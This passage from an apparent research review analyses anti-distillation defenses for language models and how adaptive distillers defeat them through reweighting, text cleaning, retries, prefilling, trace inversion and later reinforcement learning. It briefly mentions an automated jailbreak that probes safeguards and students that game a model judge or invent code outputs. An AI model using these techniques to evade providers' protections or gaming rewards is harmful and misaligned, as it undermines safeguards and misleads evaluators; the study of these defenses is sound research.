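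Timing favors neither side completely. An artist's old pictures stay online with their old protection, but a model provider can change its defense quickly, and every later response will carry the new version. The provider can't change the responses that a distiller has already stored. If someone finds a way to remove the old defense from them next year, they will become good training data, though by then the teacher model may no longer be worth copying.

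A bigger difference is that distillation can partly succeed. A single jailbreak that yields instructions for a weapon is enough to do harm, so a defense that stops 90% of attempts may do little against someone who can try a hundred times. But a student that recovers 56% of the gain is less useful to its owner than one that recovers all of it. Calling a distillation defense "broken" because an adaptive student beat a passive one obscures how much of the gain the defense still blocks, which is the result that matters.

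Cost also matters in a way that it doesn't in the older work. Athalye and colleagues argue that a defense is no more robust if attacking it takes ten seconds instead of one, and Nasr and colleagues similarly dismiss defenses that a cluster of graphics processors could overcome in a day. This makes sense when the attack is cheap and the prize is large. A distiller pays for every query, and it is trying to save money in the first place. It has no reason to continue once

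$$k n c + m > B$$

where $n$ is the number of queries that an undefended copy would take, $c$ is the price of each, $k$ is the factor by which the defense multiplies the queries, $m$ is the cost of the extra work on the distiller's own computers, and $B$ is the cost of getting the same ability in the cheapest other way. Libon and colleagues make a similar point when they say that budgets should reflect what an attacker could afford compared with its next-best alternative, such as training a comparable model from scratch.

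If a distiller needs a million queries at five cents each, copying an undefended model costs $50,000 in queries (all these figures are invented). With $m$ set to zero, as in the framework, a distiller that could train independently for $2 million gives up only if the defense multiplies the number of queries more than 40 times. If a free open model is nearly as good and $100,000 of further training would close the gap, slightly more than doubling the queries is enough. The same defense could therefore be useless to a company whose model is far ahead of the open ones and sufficient for a company whose model is only slightly ahead, even though the second company has much less to protect. Treating $m$ as zero is reasonable for a small student, but it understates the costs of a company training a very large one, which might have to pay for several expensive training runs to find out which way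 of cleaning the text works.

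## How much adaptive students recover from altered outputs

Two 2026 studies tested antidistillation sampling (ADS), which favors tokens that should harm a student model trained on them, against trainers who adapt. Both used the same teacher, proxy and student models as Savani and colleagues' original experiments, so differences in the results come mostly from what the trainer did. The trainer in Allouah and colleagues' study gave more weight to the better outputs, while the one in Libon and colleagues' study cleaned up the text and sent further queries.

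### A game between provider and trainer

Allouah and colleagues treat distillation as a game. The provider moves first by choosing how to alter its model, and the trainer then chooses how much weight to give each output it has collected. If $v(x,y)$ is the learning value of output $y$ to prompt $x$, the provider wants the student's training data to have a low average learning value, and the trainer wants it to be high:

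$$\min_{\pi_{\text{rel}}} \; \max_{\pi_{\text{eff}}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[v(x,y)\big], \qquad y \sim \pi_{\text{eff}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

The released model $\pi_{\text{rel}}$ has to stay within a fixed KL divergence of the original teacher $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, so that its outputs stay useful to customers. The distribution the student effectively trains on, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$, has to stay within a fixed divergence of $\pi_{\text{rel}}$, because a trainer can favor some of the collected outputs but can't invent new ones. For a passive student, $\pi_{\text{eff}}$ is the same as $\pi_{\text{rel}}$.

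Against a fixed opponent, the best move for each side is an exponential tilt:

$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{-\lambda v(x,y)}, \qquad \pi_{\text{eff}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\eta v(x,y)}$$

The provider makes valuable outputs rarer, and the trainer gives them more weight. If $\eta = \lambda$, the two tilts cancel. The table shows this for an invented prompt with three possible outputs.

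| Output | Learning value | Original teacher | Released, λ = 1 | After reweighting, η = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.50 |
| B | 1 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| C | 0 | 0.20 | 0.53 | 0.20 |

The trainer has restored the original proportions, but at a cost. Output A is now rare and carries a large weight, so the student depends heavily on a small part of its data. Statisticians measure this loss with the effective sample size. If $r$ is an output's released probability and $w = e^{\eta v}$ is its weight,

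$$\frac{n_{\text{eff}}}{n} = \frac{\left(\sum r w\right)^2}{\sum r w^2} \approx 0.56$$

By this measure, 10,000 collected outputs are worth about 5,600. The trainer could make up for the loss by buying about 1.8 times as many outputs, or about 7.4 times as many at $\lambda = 2$. A provider can therefore make distillation more expensive even if the trainer counters the defense exactly. But at $\lambda = 2$ the probability of output A falls from 50% to under 4%, so if customers also want A, they will rarely get it.

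The exact reversal assumes that the trainer knows $v$ and that every output keeps some probability. No weight can bring back an output that the teacher never releases. In practice, the trainer has to estimate $v$, and Allouah and colleagues use

$$v(x,y) = -\nabla L(\theta) \cdot \nabla \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

where $L$ is the student's loss on held-out problems and $\theta$ stands for its weights. The value is positive if training on the output would reduce that loss. ADS uses essentially the same quantity with the sign reversed, but the provider has to compute it with a proxy, while the trainer can use the actual student. On the other hand, ADS alters individual tokens and the trainer weights whole responses, so it can't separate a good argument from the few harmful words in it.

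### What reweighting recovered

At each training step, the trainer scored the responses in the batch and gave more weight to the more valuable ones. The table shows averages over three training runs, with the student's accuracy in the last two columns. Product-of-Experts is Allouah and colleagues' own defense.

| Test | Defense | Teacher | Passive student | Adaptive student |
|---|---|---|---|---|
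| GSM8K | None | 87.2% | 57% | 56.7% |
| GSM8K | ADS | 82.1% | 34% | 51.5% |
| GSM8K | Product-of-Experts | 81.6% | 39% | 49.5% |
| MATH | None | 61.8% | 15.2% | 15.3% |
| MATH | ADS | 61.2% | 9.0% | 13.5% |
| MATH | Product-of-Experts | 60.1% | 9.0% | 12.9% |

On GSM8K, ADS lowered the passive student's accuracy by 23 points but the adaptive student's by only 5 or 6. Reweighting made almost no difference when the teacher was undefended, but it helps when some outputs are much worse than others. In one low-value ADS trace, for example, the teacher began a sensible solution and then repeated the word "raiding" over and over.

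The same student model scored 3.4% on GSM8K and 11.3% on MATH when trained only on question–answer pairs. With those scores as the baseline, ADS still blocked about 11% of the possible gain on GSM8K and 44% on MATH. The MATH figure is imprecise because the possible gain was only 4 points and the adaptive student's score has a standard error of about 1 point.

Product-of-Experts uses a cheaper estimate of learning value, the difference between the log-probabilities that the teacher and the proxy student give to an output. The idea is that a student has most to learn from text that the teacher finds likely and the proxy finds unlikely. Putting this estimate into the provider's tilt gives

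$$\pi_{\text{rel}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)^{1-\gamma}\, \pi_{\text{proxy}}(y \mid x)^{\gamma}$$

which the provider applies one token at a time. At $\gamma = 0.65$, the setting used on GSM8K, the proxy has more influence than the teacher. Suppose the teacher gives one word a probability of 60% and another 30%, while the proxy gives them 10% and 40%. The teacher alone would prefer the first word two to one, but the combined model prefers the second by about the same margin.

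This defense needs no gradients, runs faster than ADS and distorts the text less. ADS looked stronger against passive students on GSM8K, but the two defenses differed by only 2 points against adaptive students, which could be chance. Whether defenses are tested against passive or adaptive students therefore affects which one a provider would choose and how much protection it expects.

A further experiment on GSM8K makes the result more convincing. Allouah and colleagues discarded every trace that contained characters from an unexpected script or repeated a token more than eight times in a row. This filtering raised the passive student's score by only 2.6 points under ADS and 5.5 under Product-of-Experts. Students trained by reweighting the full set scored 15.7 and 12.7 points higher, respectively, than students trained on the filtered traces.

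In the second, they replaced the 3-billion-parameter proxy with a proxy half that size. ADS at its old strength then cut the teacher's accuracy to 21%, so they weakened ADS. With the teacher back at 81.6%, the passive student scored 39.8% and the adaptive student scored 51.7%.

The trainer in these experiments didn't send new queries or edit any text. A real distiller could do both, so Allouah and colleagues treat their results as a lower bound on how much leaks.

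### Cleaning the text and asking again

Libon and colleagues tested ADS with 5,231 GSM8K problems, focusing on settings that left the teacher at least 70% accurate. When the teacher's accuracy was near 70%, a passive student did worse after distillation than before, as in the original experiments.

The simplest countermeasure was to delete repeated text. ADS often makes the teacher repeat a word or line until it reaches the length limit, and a program can remove the repeats without extra queries or any knowledge of the defense. This alone raised the student above its score before distillation at every setting in the range. It probably worked better than Allouah and colleagues' filter because it kept the useful reasoning in each trace, while the filter discarded whole traces.

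Asking again after a wrong answer didn't help much when the total number of queries was fixed at 5,231, because each retry used a query that could have gone to a new problem. Retrying became useful when Libon and colleagues raised the limit in steps to four times the number of problems, and the student's accuracy rose with the limit. At the three weakest settings, a student trained with twice as many queries as problems was almost as accurate as one trained on ordinary text.

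The matched-utility budget gives a distiller as many attempts as an honest user would need. If the teacher solves each problem 70% of the time, that is $1/0.7 \approx 1.43$ attempts per problem on average, or about 7,470 queries for the 5,231 problems.

Users need more attempts on average if some problems are harder than others. Suppose the teacher always solves half of the problems and solves each of the rest 40% of the time. It is still right 70% of the time overall, but users need an average of $(1 + 2.5)/2 = 1.75$ attempts. Libon and colleagues estimated the average from problems that the teacher solved within 16 attempts. Their estimate was too low because it left out the hardest problems, but at the stronger settings that many attempts were still enough for an almost complete recovery. They interpolated the recovery scores from the budgets they had tested.

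In another test, the trainer could choose the first word of each response, as some APIs allow. Starting every response with the same ordinary word raised the student's accuracy by about 5 points at each budget. With the larger budgets, recovery was almost complete at every setting in the range. ADS has the most influence when several possible next tokens have similar probabilities, because a small push can then change which one is chosen. Fixing the first word made the teacher's later words more predictable, so ADS had less influence on them.

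Some countermeasures helped little or not at all. Deleting words to which the student assigned low probability made matters worse, and discarding traces with wrong answers helped only slightly. Adding back phrases like "hmm" and "wait", the reverse of what PART does, also had little effect. When ADS was strong enough to push the teacher's accuracy far below 70%, extra queries stopped helping because few of the new responses were any better.

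The best way to clean responses collected in a single pass was to have GPT-4o mini mark the noisy tokens for deletion. It could only delete, so it added no knowledge of its own. With this cleaning, the student lost about one point of accuracy for each point the provider lost. Allouah and colleagues' result on GSM8K is similar, since ADS lowered the teacher's accuracy by 5 points and the adaptive student's by 5 or 6. Passive students had seemed to lose more than four times as much for the same loss to the provider.

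### Nine simpler defenses

Many simpler defenses fail even when the trainer doesn't adapt. In *DistillGuard*, Jiang had Qwen3-14B answer 10,000 prompts, altered the responses in nine ways, and trained a student model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on each version. The table gives the student's results. HumanEval+ has 164 programming problems, and MT-Bench is a set of conversations that another model scores out of ten.

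| Defense | MATH-500 | HumanEval+ | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 91.5% | 8.20 |
| Light paraphrase | 66.0% | 92.7% | 8.08 |
| Moderate paraphrase | 63.4% | 90.9% | 8.24 |
| Heavy paraphrase | 69.4% | 90.2% | 8.41 |
| 5% wrong answers | 66.6% | 91.5% | 7.84 |
| 15% wrong answers | 65.6% | 89.0% | 7.75 |
| 30% wrong answers | 66.6% | 93.9% | 7.63 |
| Reasoning removed | 31.4% | 93.9% | 7.74 |
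| Cut off at 512 tokens | 64.4% | 93.3% | 8.10 |
| Cut off at 1,024 tokens | 67.4% | 89.0% | 8.11 |

A score near 68% on 500 problems has a standard error of about 2 points, so most of the differences in the mathematics column could be due to chance. Replacing 30% of the responses with deliberately wrong ones had no clear effect on mathematics or programming scores, although the MT-Bench score fell steadily as the share of wrong answers rose. No defense lowered programming scores much. Jiang suggests that code contains its own reasoning, so a student can learn the method from the finished program.

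The student was already a capable model, so it may have learned little from the undefended responses, which would leave little for a defense to block. Jiang doesn't report the student's scores before distillation, so we can't tell how much it improved.

The one large effect, the student's fall to 31.4%, is also hard to interpret. Removing the reasoning reduced the *teacher's* accuracy on MATH-500 from 78.4% to 12.6%. Deleting the reasoning from a finished solution shouldn't change the final answer, so the procedure probably lost or garbled many of the answers too. Those bad answers may explain part of the student's fall.

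### Defenses that leave nothing to reweight

Reweighting is effective against ADS because good traces remain among the bad ones. It relies on the assumption that no output is ruled out, which fails when a provider rewrites every trace. The trainer then has to repair the text or add something to it.

In the best example, Ma and colleagues' trace rewriting reduced a 3-billion-parameter Llama student's accuracy on GSM8K from 57.7% to 8.6%, using a rewriter much larger than the teacher. When the 7-billion-parameter teacher rewrote its own traces, the student's accuracy still fell to 30.2%.

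Ma and colleagues tried two countermeasures. The first paraphrases the rewritten traces with Parrot, a small paraphrasing model. The second, a training method called KPOD, gives more weight to the most informative steps in a trace. The student did worse with either one than with ordinary training on the rewritten traces. The researchers think paraphrasing destroyed the structure that remained in the traces.

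Allouah and colleagues found a simpler explanation for why so little could be recovered. Most of the rewritten traces no longer contained an argument for paraphrasing to restore. In the 5,231 rewritten GSM8K traces that Ma and colleagues had published, the median length had fallen from 240 words to 2, and about 72% had five words or fewer. Ma and colleagues' results fit this explanation, since the same student scored 5.2% after training on final answers alone, not far below the 8.6% it scored after training on rewritten traces.

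On GSM8K, the method seems to work mainly by withholding the reasoning. That may be a good defense, but it isn't evidence that a provider can give users a full explanation that students can't learn from. The rewritten MATH traces may be different. Ma and colleagues had another model score 150 of them for quality, and the rewrites scored almost as high as the originals.

TraceGuard, which the revised version of *Hiding in Plain Sight* calls TARS, removes much less. It looks for "thought anchors", sentences that strongly influence the rest of a trace, such as a plan or a sentence identifying a mistake. It does this by finding the parts of the teacher's attention mechanism that repeatedly focus on a few earlier sentences, then checking which sentences those are. It deletes planning, doubt and self-checking first, and calculations and facts only after those, so a reader still has most of the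 content.

Before testing the defense, the researchers checked whether students pick up these anchors from a teacher. After a student was trained on the teacher's mathematics traces, its ranking of the most influential sentences correlated more closely with the teacher's (0.78, up from 0.70). Deleting the anchors consistently hindered students with 1 to 3 billion parameters.

The method is designed to withstand detection. It removes sentences, so it leaves no gibberish for a trainer to find and delete, as ADS does, and the researchers prove limits on how easily a statistical test could recognize the altered traces. Reweighting and retries should also help less than they do against ADS, because every trace has gaps. But Libon and colleagues point out that a defense can be hard to recognize without being hard to break. A trainer who knows about the defense could assume that every trace has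 gaps and use another model to fill them in.

*Conflict-Aware Logit Adapters for Utility-Preserving Anti-Distillation* is also designed to avoid visible damage. It trains a small addition to the teacher that shifts probability among tokens that were already likely, which should leave less gibberish for a trainer to delete. But its October 2026 threat model is still a student trained in the standard way on the traces it collects.

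### Changing the style of the reasoning

Ngo and Chattopadhyay (2026), in *Antidistillation is Cheap*, tested their defense against a stronger rewriter than Parrot. Their method adds a vector to the teacher's internal activations as it writes, which is meant to change the style of its reasoning while keeping the answers correct. To build the vector for a style, they had the teacher answer 200 problems both normally and in that style, and took the difference between the average activations.

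The provider alters responses only for users it suspects of distillation. The altered responses come in four styles: informal notes, a digression about an unrelated problem, a wrong attempt that the model later corrects, and dense jargon. The provider switches styles from one request to the next so that a distiller can't learn to recognize a single pattern.

An even mix of the styles lowered accuracy on mathematics tests by about 6 to 12% for students with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Single styles sometimes lowered it much more. Digressions alone reduced one student's accuracy on GSM8K by up to 32%, although the teacher was more accurate in that style than in any other.

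Paraphrasing with DIPPER, a model that rewords and reorders whole paragraphs, didn't undo the damage. Ngo and Chattopadhyay did undo it by prompting Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct to remove irrelevant passages and put the rest into plain language, without mentioning the four styles. The cleaned traces were easy to learn from, and those that originally had digressions, false starts or jargon were better training data than the informal notes, probably because they were longer and more detailed. A defense that survives a small paraphraser may still fail against an ordinary language model.

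The defense also depends on identifying distillers. Ngo and Chattopadhyay varied the share of altered responses and found a pronounced effect only at 75% or more. At 50% or less, the student did about as well as one trained on normal responses. A distiller who kept half of its requests from being flagged would lose almost nothing, even without cleaning the text.

The 14-billion-parameter rewriter succeeded, but a model of that size can solve many of these grade-school math problems itself, so some of what the student learned may have come from the rewriter. A rival copying a much stronger teacher would have no rewriter as capable as that teacher. Cleaning up a correct solution is usually easier than finding one, but these experiments can't measure how much easier it is on problems that only the teacher can solve.

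## Whether the damage survives reinforcement learning

A rival that has trained a student on altered outputs can continue training it with RL, as developers of reasoning models usually do, so a defense has to do damage that lasts through RL.

Most evaluations stop before reinforcement learning (RL). The defense in *Answer-then-Edit* (2026) aims to minimize the score of a student fine-tuned on the defended text, and Ngo and Chattopadhyay also scored their students straight after distillation. Anthropic tested its own defenses by fine-tuning base models on transcripts from its services, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The defenses clearly reduced the models' gains in agentic coding and cybersecurity, but results in biology were mixed. Javaheri and colleagues list this test among the evaluations that included no RL. OpenAI's experiment with summaries, which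 ended with a light round of RL, came later.

### Distillation, RL and both together

To find out what a capable rival would do, Javaheri and colleagues trained the same base models by distillation, by RL, and by distillation followed by RL, all on the same mathematics questions. The teacher was a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained with RL, except that the smallest student had a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher. The scores are averages over GSM8K, MATH500 and Minerva Math, a larger set of competition problems. The researchers lacked the resources to run RL on distilled models with more than 3 billion parameters.

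| Student | Before training | Distillation alone | RL alone | Distillation, then RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 24.3% | 35.8% | 40.3% | 41.6% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 34.5% | 61.1% | 64.6% | 65.1% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5% | 71.6% | 72.6% | 73.1% |
| Gemma 2B | 10.6% | 13.5% | 14.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 2.2% | 19.8% | 24.3% | 30.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 70.0% | 80.1% | 82.2% | – |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 65.2% | 84.7% | 79.3% | – |
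| Llama-3.1-8B | 16.1% | 36.6% | 64.7% | – |

Distillation followed by RL gave the best score for all five students that received both. But distilling first added only 0.5 to 1.3 points over RL alone on the Qwen models, compared with more than 6 points on Llama and Gemma.

RL alone beat distillation alone in every case except Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model tended to answer by writing Python code and then inventing the code's output. The invented output was often right, so RL strengthened this behavior. Distillation removed it because the teacher's traces contained no such code.

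It's less clear that RL beats distillation in general. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) reports that distilled small models often outperform small models trained directly with RL. Javaheri and colleagues also capped test answers at 2,048 tokens, which may penalize students that copy a teacher's long reasoning. When they gave the 7-billion-parameter Qwen student a newer teacher, Qwen3-14B, its average fell from 80.1% to 54.4%. Their argument doesn't depend on RL beating distillation, though, because a rival has a reason to use RL as long as it improves a distilled student, which it did all five times.

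### Why distillation helps RL

Accuracy after distillation can hide what a student has gained. A better measure for this purpose is pass@k, the probability that a model solves a problem at least once in $k$ attempts. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

The score for the whole test is the average over its problems, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. The table shows two invented students on a two-problem test.

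| Student | Success rate on problem A | Success rate on problem B | pass@1 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained by RL alone | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |
| Distilled | 50% | 10% | 30% | 78% |

The distilled student is less accurate but has more to gain from RL. With eight attempts at problem B, it has a 57% chance of getting at least one correct answer, and RL can make that answer more likely. The other student never solves problem B, so RL has no correct answer to reinforce. Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) point out in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* that GRPO makes progress on a problem only when at least one attempt is correct. Both their study and Javaheri and colleagues' used GRPO as the RL method.

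Researchers don't know $p$, so they sample $n$ answers, count the $c$ correct ones, and estimate

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

The fraction is the chance that $k$ answers drawn from the sample are all wrong. Javaheri and colleagues sampled 256 answers per question and found the same pattern as in the example, with RL raising accuracy more and distillation raising pass@k more when $k$ was large. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) likewise found that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 had a consistently higher pass@k than its base model, while RL was limited by the base model's abilities. In *Phi-4-Mini-Reasoning* (2025), distillation raised pass@k substantially, and RL then improved performance by about another 7 points.

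Javaheri and colleagues explain this by comparing what the two kinds of training penalize. Distillation in effect minimizes

$$\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p_\theta) = \sum_y q(y) \log \frac{q(y)}{p_\theta(y)}$$

where $q(y)$ is the teacher's probability for a response and $p_\theta(y)$ is the student's. The penalty is large when the student almost never writes something that the teacher writes often. The student therefore spreads its probability over all of the teacher's approaches, and some of it lands on wrong answers.

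RL with a small bonus for varied answers minimizes a divergence in the opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p_\theta \,\|\, q^*)$. Here $q^*$ is an imaginary ideal teacher that strongly prefers correct answers:

$$q^*(y) \propto e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

The reward $r(y)$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ is the size of the bonus. The sum now weights each response by how often the *student* writes it, so the student loses almost nothing by never using a correct method. RL concentrates probability on correct answers the student can already find. Distillation increases the number of correct answers it can find, and RL makes it produce them reliably. Javaheri and colleagues call this explanation of the pass@k results speculative, though it fits them well.

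A defense may lower a student model's accuracy without doing lasting harm. The student may still learn a method from a garbled trace but use it badly, and reinforcement learning can then improve how well it uses that method.

### Antidistillation sampling before and after RL

The researchers tested this with ADS. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen student on traces from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher at three strengths of poisoning. These cut the teacher's own performance by 10%, 30% and 86%. They repeated the two weaker levels with a Llama-3.2-3B student and a 7-billion-parameter teacher. The table gives average accuracy on the same three tests.

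| Training text | Qwen, before RL | Qwen, after RL | Llama, before RL | Llama, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No distillation | 24.3% | 40.3% | 12.1% | 24.3% |
| Normal traces | 38.0% | 40.6% | 18.5% | 27.9% |
| Low poisoning (teacher −10%) | 34.9% | 40.8% | 17.1% | 22.3% |
| Mild poisoning (teacher −30%) | 30.7% | 41.3% | 14.0% | 21.4% |
| High poisoning (teacher −86%) | 13.1% | 34.3% | – | – |

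For the Qwen student, RL erased the damage from low and mild poisoning. Mild poisoning had lowered its score by 7.3 points before RL, but afterwards it scored slightly above the student trained on normal traces. High poisoning still lowered the score by 6.3 points after RL, but at that level the teacher was also useless to customers. Javaheri and colleagues think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept.

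However, the defense had almost nothing to protect, because distillation on normal traces barely changed the Qwen student's final score. The student reached 40.3% with RL alone and 40.6% when distillation came first. Sampling error on the three tests is about one point, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The experiment shows that RL can repair a student damaged by altered text, but it can't show that RL recovers the benefit of distillation. In a separate test, Javaheri and colleagues found that Qwen2.5 models performed equally well after RL whether or not they had been distilled first.

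The Llama experiment is more informative, and the defense did better in it. Distillation on normal traces added 3.6 points to the score from RL alone. With low or mild poisoning, the student scored lower after RL than the one trained with RL alone, so a rival would have done better to skip distillation. The score for RL alone is the same as in the earlier comparison, which used easier training questions, so it may be a rough baseline. But the student trained on normal traces also beat the one with low poisoning by 5.6 points after RL, and that gap doesn't depend on the baseline.

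Javaheri and colleagues suggest that the poisoned Llama students may just have had a worse teacher. They could check by raising an ordinary teacher's temperature until it also lost 10% of its performance, then training a student on its traces. If that student did as badly after RL as the poisoned ones, the particular words ADS chooses wouldn't matter. The provider would still have protected its model, but only by making it substantially worse for customers. Weaker settings of ADS had no clear effect on the Llama student even before RL.

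The title *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* overstates the paper's evidence on ADS, although the paper also includes a test on reasoning summaries from commercial models.

### Harder tasks and tasks without an answer key

The students that went through both kinds of training had at most 3 billion parameters, and every task was mathematics with checkable answers. ADS was also the only defense tested that alters the teacher's words. DOGe, PART and trace rewriting might cause different kinds of damage.

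The difficulty of the tasks may matter more than the size of the models. RL alone could already produce most of these students' gains, but a rival copying a frontier model wants help with problems its student almost never solves. Suppose a student succeeds once in 1,000 attempts. Eight attempts have a 0.8% chance of producing anything for RL to reinforce. If distillation raised the success rate to one in 20, that chance would rise to 34%. A defense that prevented this improvement could do damage that is hard to repair with RL, because RL depends on those early successes.

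For tasks that can't be scored automatically, such as legal advice or fiction, the rival also has to find a source of rewards. It can use another model as a judge, as Anthropic says DeepSeek did with Claude, but a student model can learn to get higher scores from a judge without improving at the task. Damage from altered text should therefore last longer on these tasks, though none of these experiments tested that. This may do little to protect the most valuable targets. Anthropic says the campaigns it found went after agentic reasoning, tool use and coding, and software tests can score much of that work.

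Running RL on every student would take a lot of time and compute. In Kang and colleagues' study of models with up to 12 billion parameters, a single run took up to five days. They found that pass@64, which can be measured without RL, was a better guide to results after RL than accuracy was. For one Llama model fine-tuned in many different ways, the ranking by pass@64 had a correlation of 0.95 with the ranking after RL, compared with 0.75 for the ranking by accuracy. Researchers who can't run RL could at least report their students' pass@64 with and without the defense.

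Testing after RL might reveal defenses that work better than they first appear to. Kang and colleagues found that training on only the shortest examples raised scores quickly but led to significantly worse results after RL. A defense that made a teacher's solutions less varied might harm a distiller's model in the same way, with little sign of the damage until RL began.

### When a larger RL bill is enough

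If a student trained on defended outputs can catch up, but only with more RL, the defense has failed under Libon and colleagues' framework, which doesn't count the extra computation. But the rival's next-best alternative is RL without distillation, and by that comparison the defense succeeds if it removes the computational savings that made distillation attractive.

In a hypothetical example, a rival needs $1 million of RL to reach its target without a teacher. After distillation on $50,000 worth of normal outputs, it needs only $300,000 of RL, so it saves $650,000. If a defense raises the RL cost to $600,000, the rival still saves $350,000 and will probably still distill. At $950,000, it saves nothing. The defense could still be useful below that cost if the extra RL delays the rival's model by several months.

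Javaheri and colleagues compared scores after the same RL recipe, so they didn't measure how much RL each student would need to reach a given score, which is what a provider needs to know. That amount could also change quickly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a method that matches RL with 10 to 100 times less computation by having a model learn from feedback on each token of its own attempts. More efficient training would reduce the extra computation that a defense can force on a rival, but it would also reduce the computation that the rival saves by distilling.

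### Judging requests together

Javaheri and colleagues doubt that any defense applied to one response at a time can work across all subjects. They propose batch-level defenses, which examine many related requests together and intervene while a distiller is still collecting data. If the distiller never gets the text, it can't use RL to build on what a student model would have learned from it.

A single request is weak evidence of who sent it, but the evidence accumulates over many requests. If each request is 1.1 times as likely to come from a distiller as from an honest user, and the requests are independent, a hundred of them together are about 14,000 times as likely. If the distiller spreads those requests over a hundred accounts, the ratio for each account is only 1.1, unless the provider can link the accounts. Javaheri and colleagues consider this the main difficulty because attackers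 reportedly use many accounts in different places. They think providers' existing batch-level methods probably detect campaigns only in hindsight.

A working method would also help against attacks that leave no text to imitate. One such attack uses a model's grades as rewards for RL. Another, Boundary Point Jailbreaking, automatically sends a model many queries to find a way past its safeguards.

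Ngo and Chattopadhyay's defense combines the two approaches by altering responses only after a detector has flagged the user. They prefer this to a ban, which would alert the distiller, who could then open new accounts. A distiller who doesn't notice the altered text keeps paying for it and discovers the problem only after training a student. But the defense works only if most of the training responses are altered, so the detector would have to catch most of the distiller's requests.

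Detection would also have to catch distillers early. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful distillation attack requires roughly 10,000 or more transcripts. Muennighoff and colleagues trained s1 on only 1,000, though they chose those from 59,000. A rival that needs distillation only to give its student some early successes before RL might manage with fewer.

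## What students learn from answers and summaries alone

A provider that hides its model's reasoning still returns the answer and usually a summary. A distiller can train a student on these as they are, or it can first have another model write out the missing reasoning, which Anthropic says Moonshot tried to do with Claude. Either way, the share of the gain that the distiller recovers is

$$R = \frac{S_{\text{visible}} - S_0}{S_{\text{full}} - S_0}$$

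Here $S_{\text{visible}}$ is the student's score after training on what the provider shows or on anything rebuilt from it. $S_{\text{full}}$ is its score after training on the full traces, and $S_0$ is the best score the rival could reach without the teacher.

### Training on the summaries as they are

The commercial summaries that Allouah and colleagues collected worked well on grade-school problems. On GSM8K, their Llama-3.2-3B student scored 0.8% before training and 3.4% after training on question–answer pairs. Training on summaries instead gave scores of 51.8% (Gemini 3 Flash), 53.6% (Claude Sonnet 4.6) and 54.8% (GPT-5.4 mini). The same student reached 57% on full traces from a 7-billion-parameter open teacher, so the commercial summaries raised its score about as much as that weaker model's complete reasoning did. The experiment has no $S_{\text{full}}$ for the commercial models, so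 $R$ can't be calculated.

The jump from 0.8% also exaggerates how much mathematics the student learned. In two experiments by Javaheri and colleagues, the same untrained model scored 0.8% and 21.1% on GSM8K, probably because the prompts differed. The summaries therefore taught the student partly how to set out an answer. Grade-school problems also take only a few steps, and a summary can include nearly every step. On the harder MATH problems, the student scored between 12.1% and 16.3% after training on summaries, compared with 11.3% after training on question–answer pairs.

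In other experiments, summaries were much worse training data. Javaheri and colleagues found that training on summaries raised a student's score at first but left no gain after RL. Some students did worse after training on summaries than before, which is one reason to rebuild the reasoning before training.

### Training a model to fill in the reasoning

Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2026), in *How to Steal Reasoning Without Reasoning Traces*, introduced a method called trace inversion. An open model answers a set of questions, and another model summarizes its reasoning in the style of a commercial API. This gives complete examples of a question $x$, an answer $y'$, a summary $b'$ and the trace $r'$ behind them. A third model, the inverter, learns to produce the trace from the rest by minimizing

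$$L(\phi) = -\log p_\phi(r' \mid x, y', b')$$

where $\phi$ stands for the inverter's weights. The inverter then receives the closed model's answers and summaries and writes a trace to fit each one. The student trains on these rebuilt traces together with the closed model's answers. A second version of the inverter works from answers alone.

A rebuilt trace doesn't have to match what the closed model wrote for a student to learn from it. But if the match is close, the summary must have revealed most of the reasoning. To measure the match, Zhang and colleagues treated DeepSeek-R1's traces as hidden, rebuilt them, and compared the results with the real ones. One inverter learned from R1-Weak, their name for a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1. This is the realistic case, in which the rival's open model is much weaker than the target model.

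| How the trace was written | Average length in tokens | Token overlap (F1) | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model, given summaries | 979 | 35.4 | 17.6 |
| Inverter trained on R1-Weak, answers only | 5,434 | 49.0 | 21.7 |
| Inverter trained on R1-Weak, with summaries | 4,972 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| Inverter trained on R1 itself, with summaries | 5,767 | 64.4 | 29.2 |

R1's real traces averaged 6,131 tokens. The overlap score is $2PR/(P+R)$, where $P$ is the share of the rebuilt trace's tokens that also occur in the real one, and $R$ (here not the recovered share) is the share of the real trace's tokens that also occur in the rebuilt one. ROUGE-L counts only words that occur in the same order in both traces.

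The inverter clearly learned to match R1's length and style. The scores are weaker evidence that it recovered R1's reasoning, because any two solutions to a problem share its numbers, symbols and technical terms. An untrained model that wrote a sixth as much still scored 35. Neither measure checks whether the reasoning steps are correct.

### How much of the gain came back

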